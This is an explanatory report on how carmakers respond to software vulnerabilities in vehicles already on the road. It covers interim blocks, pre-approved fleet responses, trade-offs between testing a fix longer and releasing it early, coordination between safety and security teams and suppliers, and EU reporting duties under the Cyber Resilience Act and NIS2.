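In September 2026, Toyota's global head of software, Keiji Yamamoto, warned on behalf of the Japanese carmakers' association JAMA that the most advanced AI models had considerably increased the threat to the industry. According to AutoPro's *AI ngày càng giỏi, ô tô càng dễ bị hack* (2026), he said that such models can quickly find errors and security flaws in software. Manufacturers can use them to find flaws first, but attackers can use them too. JAMA was still discussing countermeasures.

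The warning gave no count of vehicle flaws found by AI, and older counts cannot show what changed in 2026. Grimm cites 346 new automotive vulnerabilities in 2022, about ten times as many as in 2018. The University of Gothenburg describes a study of 413 vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and 2024. De Vincenzi and colleagues forecast that AI will help attackers find and exploit flaws rapidly, perhaps across whole fleets. The evidence that AI speeds up the search for flaws is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many more reports carmakers receive.

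Even a moderate increase in reports could lengthen the wait for a fix. Suppose a team can validate ten fixes a month and receives eight reports a month that each need one. If AI raises the number of reports to 14 a month, the backlog grows by four fixes a month. After six months, 24 fixes are waiting, and a new one waits 2.4 months before validation begins. The team could combine several fixes into one update, but a larger update is harder to check for side effects.

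Manufacturers may respond by restricting access to their software. Delorme (2026) points out in *L'IA sait maintenant trouver les failles de votre voiture* that independent garages already have trouble accessing it. Further restrictions could make it harder for them to diagnose a safety defect.

### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

After the remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee that Öz describes, the permanent fix was new software that owners or dealers had to install in each car. Fiat Chrysler first had the attack's remote route blocked within the cellular network. This required nothing from owners or dealers, so it protected cars that still had the old software.

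A day later, in July 2015, the company announced the recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. The recall was still necessary because the block had not corrected the software and could not stop an attacker who reached a car by another route, such as a cable. But the block removed the most dangerous possibility, a remote attack on many moving cars, while the slower repair was under way.

### Interim responses and their safety costs

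The Jeep block closed a narrow route. Other interim responses can remove functions that people rely on:

| Interim response | Safety function it may remove | Acceptable in motion? |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic at the operator's servers | Hazard warnings and remote assistance that use those servers | Usually, if the vehicle can drive safely without the data |
| Disconnect the vehicle from the internet | Online hazard warnings and map data for driver assistance; possibly the emergency call | Usually with a driver in control; a self-driving vehicle may have to stop first |
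| Disable a feature | The protection that the feature provides, such as automatic emergency braking | Only if the driver is not relying on it at that moment |
| Isolate a control unit | Every function that needs its data, such as stability control | Only with a tested fallback |
| Reduced driving mode | The power to accelerate out of danger | Only gradually and after a warning |
| Advice not to drive | None in the vehicle, but someone may be unable to reach a hospital | The driver should continue to a safe parking place |

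**Blocking traffic at the servers** is often the mildest choice, because the manufacturer can reverse it quickly and doesn't have to change the cars' software. It can also work against safety defects. In the 2025 Jeep Wrangler case, a server change prevented further power losses before a permanent remedy existed. But if the manufacturer blocks all remote commands to stop thieves from unlocking cars, it also can't remotely unlock a car for a parent whose child is trapped inside.

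**Disconnecting the vehicle** can disable its automatic emergency call. In the European Union, new car models must be able to call the emergency number 112 automatically after a serious crash. The call uses the mobile network rather than the public internet, so it should still work if only internet traffic is blocked, but not if the whole cellular connection is switched off. Some manufacturers also route emergency calls through their own call centres, which may depend on servers that the disconnection cuts off.

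A disconnected vehicle may also be unable to send monitoring data or to receive the fix or a safety command. If BMW had disconnected a car with automated driving, for example, it could no longer remotely disable the function on a dangerous section of road.

**Disabling a feature** requires comparing the risk from the attack with the accidents the feature prevents. Suppose an attacker could make cars brake without reason by forging radar messages. Switching off automatic emergency braking would stop the attack. But if the feature prevents five serious crashes a week across the fleet, leaving it off for 12 weeks would allow 60. It is safer for the change to take effect the next time the car starts, because a driver who has taken both hands off the wheel needs a warning and time to take over.

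**Isolating a control unit** can also disable functions in other units that rely on its data. For example, a truck's brake controller supplies speed data to other units, so cutting it off from the network could disable the speedometer and dynamic steering as well as stability control. Disconnecting only the trailer's communication line would be safer in this case, although the driver might lose the warning lamp for the trailer's brakes.

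**A reduced driving mode** limits speed or power so that a vehicle can still reach a workshop. Engineers design it for faults, but it may depend on the control unit that an attacker has taken over. It can also create a new hazard. If a car slows to 50 km/h on a motorway where others drive at 120 km/h, a driver 100 metres behind has about five seconds to react.

**Advising owners not to drive** requires no change to the vehicle, but it works only if they receive the advice and follow it. It also doesn't protect a parked car from an attack.

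### Responses approved in advance

An interim response may come too late if the manufacturer has to develop and approve it after an attack begins. Grimm proposes developing, testing and approving a set of responses together with the vehicle. These responses stay inactive until an analyst activates them by radio. The proposal builds on earlier research that distinguished three speeds of response: switching to a prepared fallback within minutes, isolating affected components through a configuration change within days, and delivering a software update within weeks.

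Grimm started from the responses used in ordinary IT and dropped those that do not suit a vehicle. Selectively deleting malicious code, for instance, would require changes to memory that nobody can approve before knowing what the code is. The resulting list has 32 entries:

| Aim | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: limit the attack | 18 | Disable the internet connection; stop a program; shut down a control unit |
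| Eradication: remove the attacker's code or access | 7 | Restart a control unit; return to earlier software |
| Observation: learn more about the attack | 4 | Keep more detailed logs; make intrusion detection more sensitive |
| Recovery: restore normal operation | 3 | Issue new digital certificates; install an update |

Not all of these can be ready in advance, because new software still needs its own approval and one eradication measure is to destroy and replace a part in a workshop. The vehicle's firewall, which controls the traffic between networks, can carry out 10 of the 18 containment responses. These include separate blocks for the public internet, the manufacturer's servers, Wi-Fi, charging, diagnostics and communication with other vehicles, so an analyst can choose a narrow block that does not affect the emergency call.

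An activation proceeds as follows:

1. After analysing an incident, an analyst in the vehicle security operations centre (VSOC) selects the responses and the vehicles.
2. The centre sends each vehicle a list of actions over an encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity. Each action has a type, a start time and an end time. If necessary, it also names a target, such as a particular control unit.
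3. A response controller in the vehicle reads the list and reports any action that the vehicle does not support.
4. The controller translates the other actions into settings for that model. To disable the internet connection, it may have to address the telematics unit in one model and the infotainment system in another.
5. At the start time, the controller activates the settings and reports whether this worked. At the end time, it resets them.

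With start and end times, a response can continue after the vehicle restarts, and a vehicle that was cut off completely reconnects when the response ends. But the end time can be hard to choose. Suppose an analyst disconnects a fleet for 12 weeks and the fix takes 14. If the block also covers the connection to the VSOC, the analyst cannot extend it, and the cars come back online two weeks too early. If the analyst chooses 20 weeks to be safe, the cars cannot download the fix when it is ready. An exception for the VSOC and the update server would avoid both problems, unless the attacker is using one of those servers.

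The format has no field for the vehicle's speed or driving situation, so at a start time of 18:00, one car could be in a garage and another in the fast lane. The manufacturer would have to build conditions for speed or driving situation into the vehicle. AUTOSAR's firewall specification already allows rules that apply only in certain states, such as when the vehicle is parked. Grimm's list also gives each response's aim and the component that carries it out, but not the safety functions that the response removes. The list includes a full shutdown of the vehicle, which no manufacturer should allow while the vehicle is moving.

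Safety engineers would have little time to supply this missing information during an attack, but approving responses in advance would give them that time. They would have to assess combinations as well as single responses. For example, blocking either Wi-Fi or the cellular connection may be harmless if the other can still carry hazard warnings, but blocking both would stop the warnings. If an analyst could freely switch 18 containment responses on or off, there would be 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, so a manufacturer would probably have to approve a small number of fixed combinations.

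Experiments that Grimm cites suggest some responses can work quickly. In a test network, an automatic response blocked a malicious data stream within 328 milliseconds. In another test, programs were moved to a different computer and were running again within 1.7 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels 51 metres in that time. Such a delay may be acceptable for navigation, but hardly for steering, where the fault-tolerant time interval is much shorter.

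The headlight demonstration included two of the responses, requesting more detailed logs and cutting the truck's outside connection. No further traffic to the attacker's server appeared after the connection was cut, so the containment worked in that case. However, disconnecting the truck could not restart the crashed headlight program or remove the attack program from the dashboard computer. Restarting a program is a separate response on the list, and the attack program could crash the headlights again after a restart.

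The prototype also cannot verify that a response has worked. Its activation channel needs better protection, because someone who took over the VSOC could send a harmful response to the whole fleet at once. Grimm suggests studying whether activation should require more than one proof of identity. The most fundamental open problem is safety certification, which normally relies on fixed, thoroughly tested behaviour, while these responses deliberately change how a vehicle behaves on the road.

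### Waiting or releasing early

Even with an interim response in place, a manufacturer has to decide how long to test the fix. Suppose a million cars share a vulnerability and full testing would take another 12 weeks. Each week, there is a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that endangers 10,000 cars. The expected number of endangered cars is:

12 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 120

The manufacturer could release the fix immediately instead. If the rushed fix has a dangerous fault in one car in 5,000, it endangers 1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 200 cars, so waiting is better. But if the weekly chance of an attack is 0.2 percent, waiting endangers 240 cars and an immediate release is better. The two options endanger the same number of cars when the weekly chance is about 0.167 percent.

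The third and fourth rows of the table show options in between. In the third, six weeks of testing reduce the fault rate to one car in 20,000. In the fourth, an interim block stops 90 percent of attacks, but the loss of hazard warnings endangers 20 cars. The table assumes that all cars install the fix on the day of its release and that a fully tested fix has no dangerous fault.

| Option | Cars endangered at 0.1% a week | Cars endangered at 0.2% a week |
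|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | 200 | 200 |
| Wait 12 weeks | 120 | 240 |
| Release after 6 weeks | 60 + 50 = 110 | 120 + 50 = 170 |
| Wait 12 weeks with the interim block | 12 + 20 = 32 | 24 + 20 = 44 |

The spread of possible outcomes matters as well as the average. At 0.1 percent a week, the chance of an attack during the 12 weeks is about 1 percent, but an attack would put 10,000 cars in danger at once. The rushed fix would almost certainly endanger about 200 cars. A manufacturer might reasonably choose the rushed fix, accepting a somewhat higher average number of endangered cars to avoid the rare catastrophe, or reject it to avoid causing a harm that it can foresee.

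The probability of an attack is the hardest number to justify. A feasibility rating does not measure how often someone will try an attack, and incident statistics are too general to give the weekly chance that someone will exploit a particular flaw in a particular fleet. Grimm cites 295 published automotive incidents in 2023, up from 60 in 2018, and these include attacks on targets as different as servers and keyless entry.

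A manufacturer's own experience is also of little help in estimating the weekly chance of an attack. Suppose a manufacturer has had 20 similar vulnerabilities, each open for 12 weeks, without a single attack. After these 240 weeks, the weekly chance could still be as high as 1.2 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, about seven times the break-even value of 0.167 percent. Showing that the chance is below break-even would take about 1,800 weeks without an attack, or almost 35 years if only one vulnerability is open at a time. By contrast, about 15,000 representative cars without a dangerous fault would be enough to show that the fix's fault rate is below one in 5,000.

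The chance of an attack can also change suddenly, for example when someone publishes an exploit. Releasing the fix can raise that chance for owners who postpone the update, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the vulnerability, especially if AI helps them do it faster.

A manufacturer can use the calculation without settling on one probability. If its experts' estimates range from 0.05 to 0.5 percent a week, the break-even value falls within that range, so the estimates alone cannot show whether waiting or releasing immediately is better. But the interim block is the best option in the table at both ends of the range, with 26 endangered cars at 0.05 percent and 80 at 0.5 percent. At 2 percent, 260 cars would be endangered even with the block, and an immediate release would be better. The manufacturer could therefore keep testing the fix while the block is in place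 and decide in advance which events, such as a published exploit or a first confirmed attack, would make it release the fix early.

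## Coordinating teams, suppliers and authorities

A carmaker needs knowledge from several teams and companies to block a connection or release a fix early. The security team understands the attack, the safety team knows what the affected function protects against, and a supplier may have the only copy of the source code. Sometimes the first company to learn of a flaw has no contract with the carmaker.

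### Three studies of how companies work

Most of the evidence on coordination comes from three studies. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) is a survey of people who work on safety. *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles* (Mohamad, Åström and colleagues, 2020) examines how vehicle makers could use security assurance cases, the security counterpart of safety cases. *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports companies' accounts of how they handle the test reports, reviews and analyses that support security claims.

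| Study | Sample | Method | Field work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleirscher and Nyokabi | 124 safety practitioners from several industries | Online survey in 2017 | Almost none |
| Mohamad and colleagues, 2020 | 28 participants from a Swedish carmaker, a Swedish truck maker and a university | Document analysis, workshop, ranking and interviews | One of 13 proposed uses |
| Mohamad and colleagues, 2024 | 12 practitioners at four automotive and two medical companies | Individual and group interviews | Remarks on incidents and long-term support |

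None of the three studies observed a team handling a field finding. In the 2020 workshop, one proposed use for a security assurance case was to evaluate a new vulnerability and decide whether the product needed a change. Ten security experts then ranked the 13 proposed uses, and this one did not reach the top five, so the researchers did not hold an interview about it.

### Separate teams and vocabularies

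Ninety-five of the survey's respondents answered questions about how safety and security groups work together. They clearly agreed that the two groups rarely interact when writing requirements or assuring the system, and that this lack of collaboration harms safety work. Only four respondents knew any method for analysing security threats. All of them were safety practitioners, and they answered before ISO/SAE 21434 existed. However, Daniel Koroll, a quality planner at Porsche, describes similar silos in Automotive IQ's *Integrating Functional Safety, Cyber Security, and AI for Smarter Development*.

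A functional safety assessor at the truck maker told Mohamad and colleagues that the compliance team dealt with safety, and with security only when a breach affected the product's safety. Unlike most of the findings, this one concerns vehicles in use. In such a company, the assessor would not hear about a headlight exploit that nobody had used yet.

Safety and security teams also use words differently. A participant from a medical software company described "one term and two people understanding it completely differently". For example, a "severe" impact could mean a heavy financial loss to a security analyst and a life-threatening injury to a safety engineer. Johnson and Kelly also write that safety engineers value openness, while security engineers regard hiding information as a legitimate protection.

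Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry* describes the same problem within cybersecurity. A carmaker's engineering, production and backend divisions produce risk assessments that are hard to compare, and some risks are not covered by any division. Fraunhofer AISEC recommends connecting the divisions' processes, tools and terms. For field findings, a carmaker could start with a short form on which the safety and cybersecurity teams use the same words for the function, the software version and the possible harm.

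### Too few security engineers

Security teams are smaller than safety teams, and Johnson and Kelly note that they are also short of qualified people. A participant from a truck maker said in the 2024 interviews, "There is totally a war out there for security competencies." Mohamad and colleagues consider this shortage the most significant challenge they found.

If one security engineer supports ten safety teams and attends a two-hour meeting with each team every week, the meetings take 20 hours, half of a 40-hour week.

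The study recommends more training and automatic report generation. The truck maker also saves effort by analysing the risks of a typical software component once and reusing the result for similar ones. Reusing the analysis could also speed up work on a field finding, provided someone checks that the vulnerable component matches the typical one.

### Evidence in different tools

Two of the six companies in the 2024 interviews keep security evidence in a central tool. One of them, an automotive supplier, uses a tool originally built for functional safety. At the other four companies, each project or team keeps its own evidence, for example in version control systems, wikis and bug trackers.

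Storing evidence centrally makes it easier to reuse and to follow up on vulnerabilities, but large companies find a central store hard to build, and it would attract attackers. Scattered evidence is easier for each team to manage, but collecting it for a function that spans several control units and a server is cumbersome. A carmaker in the study discussed a compromise in which only frequently used evidence goes into a shared store. Some participants preferred an index that links to the evidence in its existing location.

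For vehicles already on the road, old requirements and tests may also not be labelled as relevant to security, so engineers often cannot tell which ones are. For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk interviewed 14 people in Sweden and India about changes to an automation system. According to Gleirscher and Nyokabi's summary of this line of work, the engineers felt overwhelmed by the information and struggled to trust and update earlier analyses.

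A security assurance case could serve as the index. The safety assessor at the truck maker expected it to be an umbrella document that assessors would use to find the right analyses. In *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, Mohamad (2021) developed CASCADE, a method for building such a case around a product's assets and checking the quality of its argument. Security experts at a large vehicle manufacturer judged it suitable for their development process. The worked example came from ISO/SAE 21434 rather than a field finding, so the evaluation provides little evidence of how quickly a team could update a case after a new vulnerability.

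### Who decides when the teams disagree

A security team may want to disconnect a fleet immediately, while the safety team objects because the cars would lose their hazard warnings. Johnson and Kelly think a specialist in one discipline is unlikely to have the overview and authority to judge the effect on the other. They also warn that someone who knows little about the other discipline may be overconfident.

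The 2024 interviews show that companies spread responsibility for security evidence alone across many roles. Developers create the evidence, product owners and risk owners own it, security officers collect it, and auditors and management oversee it. None of these roles is responsible for settling disputes with the safety team, although the interviews were about evidence rather than disputes.

Leaving the question open can delay safety decisions, and of all the obstacles in the 2017 survey, respondents agreed most about the harm done by such delays. Thirty-six percent also said that economic factors often strongly influence how their organisations handle hazards, so it matters whose budget pays for a decision.

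A manufacturer can settle most of this before an attack, for example with an allocation like this one:

| Decision | Possible decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Activate a response that both teams have already approved | The security analyst on duty |
| Activate a response that nobody has assessed for safety | A safety manager and a security manager together |
| Release a fix before testing is complete | An executive responsible for both disciplines |

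Each decision-maker needs a deputy, because attacks also happen at night and on holidays.

### One team, two teams or a board

In a joint safety and security team, nobody has to hand findings over, and security engineers can follow safety decisions without extra meetings. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles*, an opinion article from April 2026, reports that the same systems engineers already cover both disciplines in many automotive companies, but argues for separating the disciplines. It warns that joint teams treat security as part of safety and assume that a safe vehicle must be secure. Money for product security typically comes from the safety budget, and in some companies security loses when the two compete. The article gives no figures, but the concern is plausible where safety engineers greatly outnumber security engineers.

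Johnson and Kelly propose two teams with fixed exchange points. This arrangement protects each discipline's expertise and lets the security team withhold details that others do not need. The exchanges do not settle disputes between the teams, but the main drawback in field work is delay. If the teams exchange findings once a week and findings arrive at random, the average wait is 3.5 days. A daily exchange would reduce it to 12 hours but take more of the security engineers' time.

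Safety and cybersecurity teams under a common decision board keep their own methods, and the board can settle disputes because it is responsible for both risks. But the board may take hours to convene, and its members may understand the problem less well than their advisers do. Respondents to the 2017 survey rated management recommendations as the least valuable source of knowledge for safety decisions, and expert opinion as one of the most valuable. A board of only executives might therefore struggle to win the safety team's trust.

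No study has compared the three arrangements on real field findings. For a large manufacturer, the arguments are strongest for two teams that exchange findings daily, plus a small board that includes an expert from each team. The board would handle disputes and any response that removes a safety function. A supplier with three engineers for both disciplines would gain little from a board and may do better with a joint team, as long as security has its own budget.

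### Suppliers that hold the code or the analysis

In 2020, an employee of the truck maker who worked with suppliers told Mohamad and colleagues that the company handled safety and security differently. For safety-critical functions such as braking, suppliers explained in regular reviews how they had broken down and implemented the requirements, and some provided safety cases. For security, the company tested only a sample of the requirements and was largely unsure whether the software it received was secure.

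This finding concerned purchasing, but the same uncertainty would slow down field work. If someone reports a flaw in a supplier's brake software, the carmaker may not know which functions use the faulty code. Mohamad and colleagues recommend that carmakers and suppliers use a common format for their security assurance cases. A supplier that wants to keep evidence private could provide a "black box" that shows whether the evidence is valid without revealing its content. A truck maker in the 2024 interviews audits its suppliers and analyses risks with their developers.

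Contracts can settle more of this in advance. Medam (2026), in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, proposes that they cover at least:

- security advisories before publication;
- the supplier's software bill of materials, which lists the components in its software;
- evidence of exploitation, in both directions;
- the content of any report the supplier makes to authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act;
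- joint decisions on whether a vulnerability applies to the vehicle and who acts;
- the date on which support ends.

Medam has not tested this list, and none of its items deals specifically with functional safety. A carmaker could add the worst-case execution time of patched code and the functions the patch may affect. The safety team could then begin its timing analysis without the source code.

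### Limits on who may know

A participant from a tool vendor predicted in the 2024 interviews that "the old way of accepting that a lot of data is open to everyone" would change. Mohamad and colleagues warn that tighter restrictions on sharing can add bureaucracy and delay. Johnson and Kelly point out that a transparent safety argument can reveal a system's weaknesses to attackers, and their framework includes steps for restricting what the teams share.

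A safety engineer can usually start work without the exploit. The engineer can find the matching entries in the hazard analysis from the affected software versions, the functions an attacker can reach and the behaviour the attacker can cause.

Legal reporting duties can also leave out companies that need the information, because they usually require reports to an authority, not to other companies whose products are at risk.

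### The 24-hour and 72-hour reports

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as chargers, apps and dashcams, but excludes vehicles and parts that fall under type-approval law. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, a notification within 72 hours and a final report later. The duty also covers products sold before it took effect. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues explain in *Get Ready* (2026) that companies previously disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary sharing.

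Reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online tool described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The tool opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Shortly before the launch, ComplexDiscovery reported that staff would have to complete each report by hand and that the tool would not accept voluntary reports at first. The tool's 72-hour counter could also show a report as overdue too early. Read literally, the legal text applies fines only from 11 December 2027.

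A safety assessment has no comparable deadline, and its length varies greatly. The 50 to 100 hours that engineers spend on change impact analysis, a figure from the interviews by Borg and colleagues, are a yearly total, so the time per analysis depends on how many they do:

| Analyses per year | Hours per analysis |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 to 10 |
| 2 | 25 to 50 |

An engineer who works eight hours a day has 24 working hours before the 72-hour deadline, or fewer if the period includes a weekend. One engineer could finish a small analysis in that time, but a large one would need several people. Testing takes even longer. Volvo needed 29 days just to reproduce its 2025 brake fault.

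The first reports will usually go out before anyone knows the full effect on safety. A charger maker may know within a day that attackers control its chargers, but the carmaker has to assess whether a connected car's battery is still protected.

A carmaker can also face several deadlines at once. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, medium-sized and large vehicle manufacturers must report significant incidents in their own systems in stages, within 24 hours, 72 hours and one month. Medam notes that one attack on the servers behind a carmaker's app could require early warnings under both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, while the report under UN Regulation 155 is due only within the year.

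### Products outside the vehicle rules

Medam classified 75 products that connect to vehicles to find out which rules apply to them. The products came from security advisories, public vulnerability records and the target lists of a hacking contest.

| Class | Products | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the vehicle regime | 47 | The Cyber Resilience Act may apply, for example to chargers and trackers |
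| Inside the vehicle regime | 11 | Vehicles, their parts and the servers that only they use |
| On the boundary | 16 | 12 lack public information needed to classify them, 3 fall under neither regime, and 1 falls under several |
| Other | 1 | A standalone service |

A trailer's brake controller, for example, falls under neither regime. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover it because it is a part made for vehicles. A trailer can be approved under Regulation 155, but Medam reads EU law as not requiring this.

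UN Regulation 10, on electromagnetic compatibility, allows makers of electronic accessories to have them approved as vehicle components. The counts depend on whether the mere possibility of this approval takes a device out of the Cyber Resilience Act, which is disputed. If it does, 22 devices such as dashcams and trackers are reclassified. The group of 47 products then shrinks to 25, and the number under neither regime rises from 3 to 25. Medam reports both counts because the legal texts support either reading. The sample describes published records rather than the market, and nobody else has repeated the classification.

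Of the 47 products, 32 can read data from a vehicle or act on it. No carmaker's risk assessment includes the makers of 28 of these. Medam found no provision that obliges a product maker to tell an affected carmaker about a vulnerability. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to look for vulnerabilities, but the product maker's duties are to authorities, users and its own component suppliers. The EU's vulnerability database adds a reported vulnerability only once a fix exists and the product maker agrees. Only a contract defines a route for sharing this information in both directions between the carmaker and the product maker.

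A carmaker that finds a flaw in someone else's product may also have trouble reporting it, because manufacturers must provide a contact address for vulnerability reports only for units sold or substantially modified on or after 11 December 2027. Until then, the carmaker can ask a CSIRT to act as an intermediary.

Medam also examined seven past cases. Only the two in which a carmaker's own group ran the affected service had no gap in the handover. In one of these, the hacker association Chaos Computer Club told Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, about a leak of location data from some 800,000 vehicles, and Cariad fixed it within about a month. In another case, in 2017, researchers told Bosch that attackers could stop a car's engine through its Drivelog Connector, a device that drivers plug into the diagnostic socket. Bosch published an advisory less than two months later, but there is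 no public record that it notified the makers of the cars.

### From a charger to a safety engineer

Phoenix Contact's CHARX SEC-3150 is a controller for charging stations. At the Pwn2Own Automotive hacking contest in January 2026, contestants targeted it in seven entries, four of which succeeded fully. On 30 July, an advisory listed 20 vulnerabilities in the product family, the worst rated 9.8 out of 10.

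Suppose that one of these flaws allowed an attacker to make a charger ignore a car's request to stop charging. To reach the engineer responsible for the battery's safety, the information would have to pass through these steps:

| Step | Where the information can stop |
|---|---|
| 1. The maker learns of the flaw | A contest is not active exploitation, so no report is due, and a report would not go to the carmaker anyway |
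| 2. The maker publishes an advisory | The carmaker may learn no details before then |
| 3. The carmaker's monitoring picks up the advisory | Nobody has listed chargers as a source of risk or set a keyword for the maker and the charging protocol |
| 4. Analysts check whether attackers are using the flaw | Only the maker may know |
| 5. The security team updates the threat analysis | The analysis may treat the charger as trustworthy |
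| 6. The security team tells the safety engineer | Only the general communication channel applies, and the details may be confidential |
| 7. The safety engineer rechecks the hazard analysis | The engineer may consider only chargers that fail by accident |

In Medam's reconstruction, the CHARX information stops at step 4, although the carmaker can still make a provisional risk assessment. Information about a flaw in another charger, Alpitronic's HYC50, stops at step 3. That charger came with default passwords for its web interface, which a search for flaws in the charging protocol would not find. The reconstruction does not cover steps 6 and 7.

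Medam proposes that makers publish their notices to users in a machine-readable format that identifies the connection to the vehicle, such as the charging protocol. Carmakers would keep a record for each category of device that owners fit themselves, even if they do not know the exact product. For products without a legal deadline, the carmaker would set its own 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, starting when it had evidence of exploitation.

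These proposals mainly help information get through the first four steps. For the handover to the safety engineer, a carmaker could automatically open a task for the battery's safety team whenever an advisory matches the charging protocol. The team would first check whether the car can disconnect its battery without relying on the charger.
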